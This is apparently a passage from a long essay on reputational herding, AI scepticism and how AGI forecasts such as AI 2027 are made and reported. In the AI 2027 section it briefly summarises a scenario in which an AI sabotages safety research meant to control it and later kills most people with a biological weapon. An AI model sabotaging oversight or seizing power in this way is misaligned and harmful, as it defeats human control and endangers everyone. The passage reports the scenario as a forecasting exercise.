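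The result depends on the assumption that able people tend to agree, even when they are wrong. In *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that smart managers each see "a piece of the same truth", while the others see unrelated noise.

Suppose Erin and then Farid forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2035, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each is equally likely to be an able forecaster or a poor one, and neither knows which they are. An able forecaster's evidence is right 80% of the time, and a poor one's 50%. If both are able, they see the same evidence. Otherwise, their evidence is independent. In 2035 an employer looks back at both forecasts and works out the probability that Farid is able.

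| Outcome | Chance that Farid is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Only Farid was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only Farid was wrong | 13% |

To get the last figure, the employer first rules out both being able, since they would then have agreed. Three equally likely cases remain. If only Farid is able, the chance that he is wrong and Erin is right is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If only Erin is able, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and if neither is, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Farid is able only in the first case, so the chance that he is able is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.25), or about 13%. When both are wrong, the same evidence may have misled two able people, so Farid's reputation hardly suffers.

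Suppose Erin has said yes, but Farid's evidence points to no. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so yes and no are equally likely to be right. If Farid says no, the employer will put the probability that he is able at 53% if he turns out to be right and 13% if he turns out to be wrong, an average of 33%. If he says yes, the figures are 65% and 46%, an average of about 56%, so he says yes. An employer who realises that Farid would have copied Erin anyway will learn nothing from his answer and stay at 50%, which is still better for Farid than 33%.

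Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the original paper, proved that a field can herd even when its able members don't share evidence. If opinion already leans slightly towards yes when Erin says yes, Farid will copy her even if their evidence is always independent, because yes is now more likely to look right.

Stock analysts behave somewhat as Farid's employer would lead us to expect. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when accuracy was equal. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* adds a model in which people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a mistake. If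 AI research works the same way, a doctoral student has more reason than a famous professor to hide an unpopular opinion.

### Rewards for dissent

In the model, Farid gains less from being right alone than from being right with Erin. In public life, people often gain more from being right alone because it brings them more attention, which the model leaves out. If 500 people correctly predict a crash, few of them become famous for it, but someone who predicted it alone may sell books about it for years.

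Michael Burry became famous for betting against American mortgages before the financial crisis of 2008. In November 2025 he started a newsletter, at $379 a year, in which he argues that AI is a bubble. Subscribers can't yet know whether he is right about AI, and they pay partly because he was right about mortgages when almost no one else was.

A correct extreme forecast is a poor guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy. A researcher on a study of *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economic forecasters, interviewed in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst record overall. Someone who keeps predicting extreme events will sometimes be right, and people tend to forget the predictions that were wrong.

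The rewards of dissent also depend on its direction. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. The effect was stronger for shares that the analyst's own firm was helping to sell, and during the stock market mania. Brokerage houses rewarded optimism, but someone writing a newsletter for people who fear a bubble has the opposite incentive, and can disagree with the Wall Street consensus while agreeing with subscribers.

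### Harsh reviewers and famous experts

Criticism can also make the critic look clever. The psychologist Teresa Amabile published a paper called "Brilliant but Cruel" in 1983, and The Dish's *How does one describe being good at sucking at something?* (2014) describes an experiment in which she had 55 students read excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews. The same person had written both, but Amabile removed the name and reworded them so that each had a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was more competent and more intelligent, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, but also crueller and less warm.

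Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) mentions related research in which people gave harsher ratings when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. So people may use harshness to impress, and it seems to work, at least on students who know the reviewer only from a few paragraphs. Readers of an AI critic usually know much more, including whether they agree with the critic. The experiment is a reason not to mistake a scornful tone for expertise, but it doesn't show that AI sceptics are scornful for effect.

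The best evidence on prominence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as more, less or the same amount of unrest in a country, and the expert gave a probability for each. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* gives a total of 82,361 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000. The first number is about three times the second, probably because the two sources count the same answers differently.

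According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat someone who gave every outcome a 33% chance, although they did beat undergraduates. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in an interview about his book on the study, that political experts are "not very good at forecasting" but "often act as if they are". Doctorates, political views and access to secret information made no difference to accuracy, but the experts whom the media liked best were the least accurate.

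Tetlock's explanation uses Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs apply one theory everywhere and express great confidence, which makes them good television guests but poor forecasters. Foxes weigh conflicting considerations and often qualify their claims. Fame may also make people more confident, and the correlation between fame and poor forecasting doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

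*The trouble with experts* objects that Tetlock's methods severely underestimate the value of expert opinion. It argues that the main problem is that politicians seize on experts' most extreme opinions and ignore what the experts agree on. That could also be true, and if journalists do the same, it would add to the bias Tetlock found. Tetlock's study did not cover technology, but both sides of the AGI debate have well-known figures with one big idea. "Scaling will get us there" and "language models are a dead end" are hedgehog positions, and we would expect to hear too much of both.

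### Hubert Dreyfus and "Alchemy and AI"

The most famous early sceptic of AI was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which also had a leading group of AI researchers. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", appeared in December 1965. Dreyfus looked at programs that played games, translated languages, solved problems and recognised patterns. In each area he found quick success on simple cases, followed by unexpected difficulty. He suggested that alchemists had also had enough early success to believe they would soon turn lead into gold.

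Dreyfus thought AI researchers had misunderstood how people think. Their programs followed explicit rules and searched through possibilities one at a time. People, he argued, have a vague awareness of the whole situation, cope with ambiguity and see what is essential without checking everything else. A chess master, for example, notices that one side of the board looks weak before calculating any moves. He thought more calculation would not make up for this in programs that lacked these abilities. He also mocked the confident forecasts of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon.

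Two histories of the field, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), record participants' memories of how personal the reaction was. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on what he called garbage. Dreyfus recalled that AI researchers at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him because he thought his colleagues were behaving badly.

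Seymour Papert, a leader of AI research at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with a long memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticised and quoting researchers out of context. His more interesting objection was that Dreyfus treated the failures of particular programs as evidence of the limits of computers in general.

By then Papert had already won a more public victory over Dreyfus, who had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess and had enjoyed retelling how a ten-year-old beat one. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for computer scientists announced that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had described the programs of the time and had never said that computers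 would always play badly. This was fair, but his remark had gone out of date in less than two years, and Mac Hack relied on the kind of search he thought so unpromising.

Dreyfus's other criticisms lasted much better. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers found it very hard to write down everyday common sense as facts and rules, much as he had expected. Some, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gave up the attempt and built machines that reacted directly to their surroundings. Crevier concluded that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved perceptive, and that people might have acted on them sooner if he had been less aggressive. Modern neural networks also fit his criticism, since they learn from examples rather than follow rules of thought written by hand.

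Dreyfus's larger conclusion, that human-like intelligence depends on having a body and growing up in a human world, has held up less well. Language models have no body and didn't grow up in a human world, yet they write software and pass professional exams. People still argue about whether the models understand what they write, but in 1965 Dreyfus was also talking about what computers could do.

Hubert Dreyfus's career survived the hostility. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968 and expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which made him much better known than most of the people who had avoided eating lunch with him. MIT Press published a new edition in 1992.

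### When enthusiasts were unpopular

Enthusiasts have also suffered professionally for unpopular opinions. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, which proved mathematical limits on simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. Neural networks fell out of favour, recovered in the 1980s and were unfashionable again by the early 2000s. The few researchers who kept working on them had trouble getting papers accepted.

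In 2012 Yann LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference and complained to the organisers about the reviews. His team's network had set records on standard tests, but some reviewers thought that a system that learned everything from data taught them nothing about vision. Later that year a neural network won the field's best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years nearly everyone in the field was using neural networks. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

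People who talked about AGI were treated with even less respect. Ben Goertzel remembers being taken for "a nutcase" in the 1990s. Shane Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that anyone who discussed AGI in the early 2000s was on the "lunatic fringe". He said that people at conferences still often rolled their eyes at him and his colleagues when they founded DeepMind in 2010. By 2026, a researcher at an AI company would be more likely to surprise colleagues by saying that AGI was impossible.

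### Sceptics and their audiences today

Whether scepticism helps or harms the sceptic now depends largely on the audience. The clearest examples of harm come from AI companies. In 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Google asked them to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru objected, and by December she no longer worked there. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed her co-author Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. In March 2021 The Verge documented a campaign of online harassment against Gebru and her supporters, much of it from anonymous accounts.

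Bender, who had co-written the same paper, kept her professorship because Google couldn't fire her and her university didn't sell language models. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on Google's ethics team, resigned in 2022 and joined the research institute that Gebru had founded. Hanna and Bender now write for readers who share many of their doubts, and they published a popular book together in 2025. Like Dreyfus, they found a large audience elsewhere for an opinion that was unwelcome among AI researchers.

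Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* complains that the industry treats sceptics as Luddites, excludes them until the harm is obvious and sometimes damages their careers. Gebru's case supports this, but we don't know how common such cases are, because no count includes researchers who leave quietly or never say what they think.

LeCun is now a sceptic himself. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta spent billions on them. He kept his post, which fits the prediction that people with high reputations can dissent with little risk. At the end of 2025 he left to found AMI Labs, which is building AI that learns how the physical world behaves. Investors put about $1 billion into it in March 2026. So investors will fund sceptics of language models who offer an alternative. LeCun,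 like Sam Altman, now has money at stake in being right.

Gary Marcus has gained and lost more visibly than most sceptics. He has testified to the US Senate, written six books and become one of the people journalists call when they want a critic. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus says that Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and LeCun have all ridiculed him, and that their followers send him hate mail. LeCun is on that list even though he doubts the same technology as Marcus. The hate mail is something Marcus reports himself, but some of the ridicule was public. In April 2022, a month after Marcus published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Altman wrote on Twitter that he would like "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

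### Casey Newton and the comforts of scepticism

The technology journalist Casey Newton thinks many sceptics are too comfortable in their view. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, he divided critics into those who believe AI is "fake and sucks" and those who believe it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year, and that people were using AI for tasks such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

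Newton accused the first camp of "staring at the floor", meaning that they collected AI's silliest mistakes and ignored its best results. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong but GPT-4 later got right. Newton feared that people who took comfort in expecting the whole business to collapse soon would not prepare for the harm that capable AI could do.

Marcus replied the next day. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come, but not soon and not from language models alone. He also rejected the choice between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, since a stupid system can still spread propaganda or help an army pick the wrong target. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the limits of language models would be reason enough to prepare. He also argued that Newton's list of successes mixed language models with other kinds of AI, so it wasn't evidence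 that language models deserved the money.

Marcus is clearly right about what he believes. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but held him partly responsible for people who do. Their dispute about the mistakes AI models make is closer. Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on his published examples, and that the models still miss slight variations. That was a reasonable worry in 2024, and the way to test it is with problems that no model has seen. Astra's results on unfamiliar games two years later favour Newton, although one benchmark isn't enough to settle what Marcus said about reasoning in general.

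Newton offers no evidence about how sceptics feel, and Marcus says that being one is "no picnic". But Willison (2024) reports a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics, including one whose members enjoy finding AI's weaknesses. Willison, who uses language models constantly, recognised himself in that description. Enjoying the search for weaknesses doesn't make people less accurate, and believing that AI will soon cure every disease is comforting too.

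Reactions to Newton's essay differed by platform and profession. On Bluesky, a social network where many critics of the industry post, the journalist Ed Zitron called Newton's rhetoric "disgraceful" and an academic called the essay a straw man. Marcus selected these responses, so they may not be typical. Karpf took a middle position in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, arguing that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. In a comment posted a year earlier, Willison (2023) had warned critics against saying that AI is useless, because anyone who has found a use for it will stop trusting them. A statement that wins applause on Bluesky can therefore lead programmers on X to stop listening to its author.

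### The mathematicians' declaration

Sceptics are safer in large groups. On 2 June 2026, a working group of 16 scholars, most of them mathematicians or computer scientists, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in Leiden in September 2025. The Star reported that more than 150 professors backed the declaration at publication (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). It has since gathered at least 2,616 signatures. Sorger (2026), the secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, announced the union's endorsement in a letter to its members.

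Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the advice to policymakers warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and tells governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. Elsewhere, Alper and colleagues complain that companies announce mathematical results in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper, before other mathematicians can examine them. These announcements may exaggerate the AI's part in a result and play down the human work it built on. Companies also present success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning.

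These objections concern how companies report results, and they could all be correct even if the results were brilliant. The declaration asks mathematicians to stay informed about what AI tools can do, to disclose when they use them and to explain AI-assisted results to the public. Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that optimists and pessimists share the worry about publicity. The signers differ in how they work. The Next Web quotes Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as saying he thinks about his ideas "without use of AI".

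Mathematicians have interests too. The declaration argues that AI threatens the way they get credit, jobs and funding, and that companies may steer research towards problems that suit their machines. People who fear for their profession have a motive to doubt AI, just as Nvidia has a motive to praise its customers. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, expects AI-generated proofs to multiply faster than human ones, which would reduce the credit for human work. Bachman can't see how the recommendations would prevent this. That is a good objection to the recommendations, but it doesn't affect whether press releases exaggerate.

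### Popularity as evidence

An opinion's popularity is evidence for it only if fewer people would hold it if it were false. Erin's forecast is informative because she followed her own evidence, but Farid's agreement adds nothing because he would have agreed whatever his evidence was. If he had disagreed, we would have learned what he knew, and also that he expected to be worse off for saying it.

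When people dissent to their own disadvantage, as Gebru did inside Google or LeCun did at a conference that disliked neural networks, it suggests that they mean what they say. This is some reason to listen carefully, but sincere people are often wrong, and employees may misjudge what they stand to lose or hope to find a better audience after they leave. Dissent is weaker evidence of sincerity when a critic's subscribers pay for it, although the arguments may be just as good.

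Stories of vindicated outsiders are also misleading as a group. We know about LeCun's rejected paper because neural networks succeeded. Reviewers have rejected thousands of papers that deserved it, and hardly anyone tells those stories. Similarly, Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that hedgehogs make more than their share of spectacularly far-sighted predictions but have worse averages than foxes. Whether Dreyfus was right about bodies and common sense does not depend on his unpopularity in 1965 or his loss at chess.

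Like the Anthropic researchers who supported Jacob Coxon, mathematicians can judge some claims better than others. They read AI companies' announcements about mathematics and can compare them with the results, so 2,616 signatures are fairly good evidence that many of those announcements are misleading. The signatures are much weaker evidence about whether skill at proving theorems will carry over to other kinds of reasoning, because mathematicians have no special insight into that.

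## How forecasts of AGI are made, reported and revised

Erin and Farid could only answer yes or no, but professional AGI forecasters usually spread their probabilities over many years. A headline has room for only one date, and there are several ways to reduce a forecast to one date.

### Modal and median years

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The other 49% covers all later years and the possibility that AGI never comes, and no later year gets more than 10%.

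| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 12% | 41% |
| 2030 | 10% | 51% |

The modal year, here 2027, is the most likely one, and the median year, here 2030, is the one by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The forecaster could honestly name either, but someone who hears only "2027" may not realise that the forecaster sees an 85% chance of AGI arriving later or not at all. The mode is usually earlier than the median, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades.

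Forecasts also move later simply because time passes. A forecaster might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 36% chance of arriving from 2028 to 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, they have to scale the remaining 85% up to 100%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 36 ÷ 85, or 42%, so the median moves beyond 2030 without the forecaster admitting a mistake.

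A computer model can produce a third kind of date. Forecasters normally run a model thousands of times with different guesses for its inputs and take the median of the results. Running it once with every input set to its median is quicker but can give a very different answer. For example, a project might have two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so the single run gives a total of four. But five of the nine possible combinations take ten years or more, so the median total is ten.

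### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, co-author Eli Lifland explained how they wrote it.

In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its models can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals a copy. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence. There are signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. An employee resigns and leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

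*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one its authors thought more likely, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps racing, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. This works, though the authors admit that humanity gets lucky.

The date in AI 2027 came mainly from Kokotajlo's judgement. His median for AGI was 2027 when Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. He thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mostly needed to train it for those. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the date because changing it would have required a lot of rewriting and they all still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, roughly their mode.

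The authors also published calculations of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One method extended the trend METR had measured in AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled humans take) that an AI completes half the time. The other estimated when AI would reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between such tests and real work. The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model was missing something. He told AXRP that the calculations mostly explained the authors' reasoning, and that the story's dates had not been derived from the calculations.

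Lifland thinks so many people read the AI 2027 scenario partly because a story feels more real than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 11%. Lifland and his co-writers knew this, and he recalled giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story.

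### titotal's criticism of the model

In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long examination of the timelines model. The most important objection concerned how fast the time horizon grows. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Lifland had given a 45% chance to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can do, takes less time than the last. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and the next doubling takes five months. Reaching tasks of about 2,000 hours, a year of human work, takes eleven doublings. If every doubling takes five months, that will take 55 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it will take 34 months, and the time horizon will become infinite after 50 months.

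titotal objected that there was very little evidence for the faster curve, and that quite different curves would fit the same few data points. The authors had also adjusted their RE-Bench forecast by judgement when they could have used the curve they had fitted, and a graph they had posted on social media did not look like the model's typical results.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve and accepted that its exact shape was fairly arbitrary. They still thought growth might well speed up, since an AI that can do a 100-year task probably has little left to learn before it can do a 1,000-year one. They also said theirs was still the best forecast of its kind and challenged others to do better. In July, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly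 because of corrections to the model.

The last part of the forecasters' defence doesn't help much, because the best forecast in a field can still be a poor one. But titotal showed only that the calculations were weak support for AGI in 2027, not that it was unlikely. The forecasters had chosen so many of the inputs by judgement that the model could add little to what they already believed, and Lifland agreed that this was a reason to distrust it. Readers had less reason to be impressed by the mathematics, but those who trusted Kokotajlo's judgement, perhaps because of a scenario he had written in 2021, could go on doing so.

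### How newspapers reported a retreat

On 31 December 2025 the authors released a new model, which gave later dates. *The Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner ran the same story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc, he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

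Kokotajlo had made no such prediction. The scenario has two endings, and the world ends in only one of them, in 2030. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in coverage by *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Washington Post* and Inc. Three of the five outlets had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. All except Inc had compared the old modal year with a date from a single run of the new model, with every input set to its median. These four had also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, but the model's website used Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

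These mistakes made the revision look much larger than it was. Someone who compared the 2027 in the scenario's title with the 2034 in Inc would have seen a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, and he had said in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

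The *AI 2027* group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. The title could also be expected to make people think the group had predicted 2027, despite the caveats in the text. The group has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

### Kokotajlo's changing median

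The AI Futures Project also published a history of Kokotajlo's forecasts, which had moved much further before *AI 2027* than after it.

| Date of forecast | Median year for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
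| April 2026 | about mid-2029 |

The early figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and Lifland later estimated the median from that. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which isn't quite the same as AGI, so part of the twenty-year drop in 2020 may come from the change in what was being forecast. Kokotajlo made his December 2022 forecast shortly after joining OpenAI. In early 2025 he moved his forecast to 2028 after Lifland's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, though he suspected that slowing gains from pretraining had already changed his intuitions.

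By the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo was moving his forecasts earlier rather than later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought both his and Lifland's AGI medians forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as AI so good that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. New models had continued METR's fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He had also been so impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the tasks an automated coder would need to complete reliably, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks.

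That second change is more open to question. New measurements are a good reason to revise a forecast, but Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold because a model impressed him, and his impression is harder for others to check.

In August 2026 the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again and tried new methods. Their preferred method estimates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

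The forecast date depends heavily on the starting estimate of how much AI speeds up work. In a survey that spring, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast. Starting from that figure would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would postpone the date to May 2029.

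Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave nearly the same answer as one based on AI companies' revenue and the older one based on time horizons. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, while some of the earlier ones allowed for governments slowing it down, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

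Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that only one of the people it tracked moved their forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. They were reacting to the same models and reading one another's forecasts, so their revisions don't independently confirm one another.

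### Progress compared with the scenario

The authors have also graded the scenario by comparing its predictions with events. In April 2026 they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In August they raised the estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places a year after publication would happen after sixteen months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

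Some predictions were close. The authors considered the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of programming, very accurate. They had put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one measure in August showed a gap of about four months. Other predictions failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as far as the authors could tell, and public attention to AI had hardly changed in a survey. They called the prediction about public attention their biggest error but wondered whether they had picked a bad measure.

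The authors graded their own work, and in August they removed some old predictions from the list, so we shouldn't read too much into the rise from 65%. Still, 70% to 90% is a surprisingly good result for a story that many people had dismissed as science fiction. It covers only the first sixteen months, before the most dramatic events are due, and those could still fall behind schedule.

### Surveys of researchers

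A single group of forecasters may be unusual, so it helps to ask more people. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is the source of the dates 2047 and 2116 that Aguilera Briones cites. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and took place in autumn 2023.

Some survey respondents estimated when machines could do every task, and their answers gave a date of 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation, and their answers gave 2116. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

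Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about a surgeon makes automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks". Respondents may also have imagined hospitals adopting the machines, despite the instructions. If so, neither date is a settled belief that they held before the survey.

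The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the years in which the chance of reaching a milestone would hit 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The 2047 date gives the two groups equal weight, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

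Changes between surveys with the same wording are easier to interpret. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for all tasks moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the following year, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than its predecessor, but this made no notable difference to the answers, so researchers did revise their expectations. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years, though none of the forecasts looked especially reliable.

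Surveys can also look newer than they are. When a journal published the survey results of Grace and colleagues, the trade publication PYMNTS presented them in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* as a study released that month. Readers could not tell from the article's opening that the answers dated from 2023.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American scientific society, asked in a survey whether "scaling up current approaches" was likely to produce AGI. In early 2025, eNCA reported that more than three-quarters of respondents thought it unlikely. The question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2032 after one more invention could agree with the majority, as could someone who thinks AGI is centuries away. The result counts against the claim that bigger language models are certain to be enough,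 but it doesn't show that most researchers thought AGI was distant.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel about AI. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. The tournament was about world politics, so their skill may not carry over fully to forecasting technology.

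Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, that use an unusually strict definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

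The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. The year by which they think AGI is as likely as not is therefore later. An overall probability of 50% is reached when 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives have occurred (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put the 50% point for those cases at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so the 62.5% point is about 2057. This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but the date in a headline like "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be several years too early.

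The institute itself has had trouble with such wording. In 2025 it described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid one. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also certain that most of the panel won't. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

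The panel's short-term forecasts have tended to be too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' expectations by late 2025. In the spring of 2026, the experts' median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

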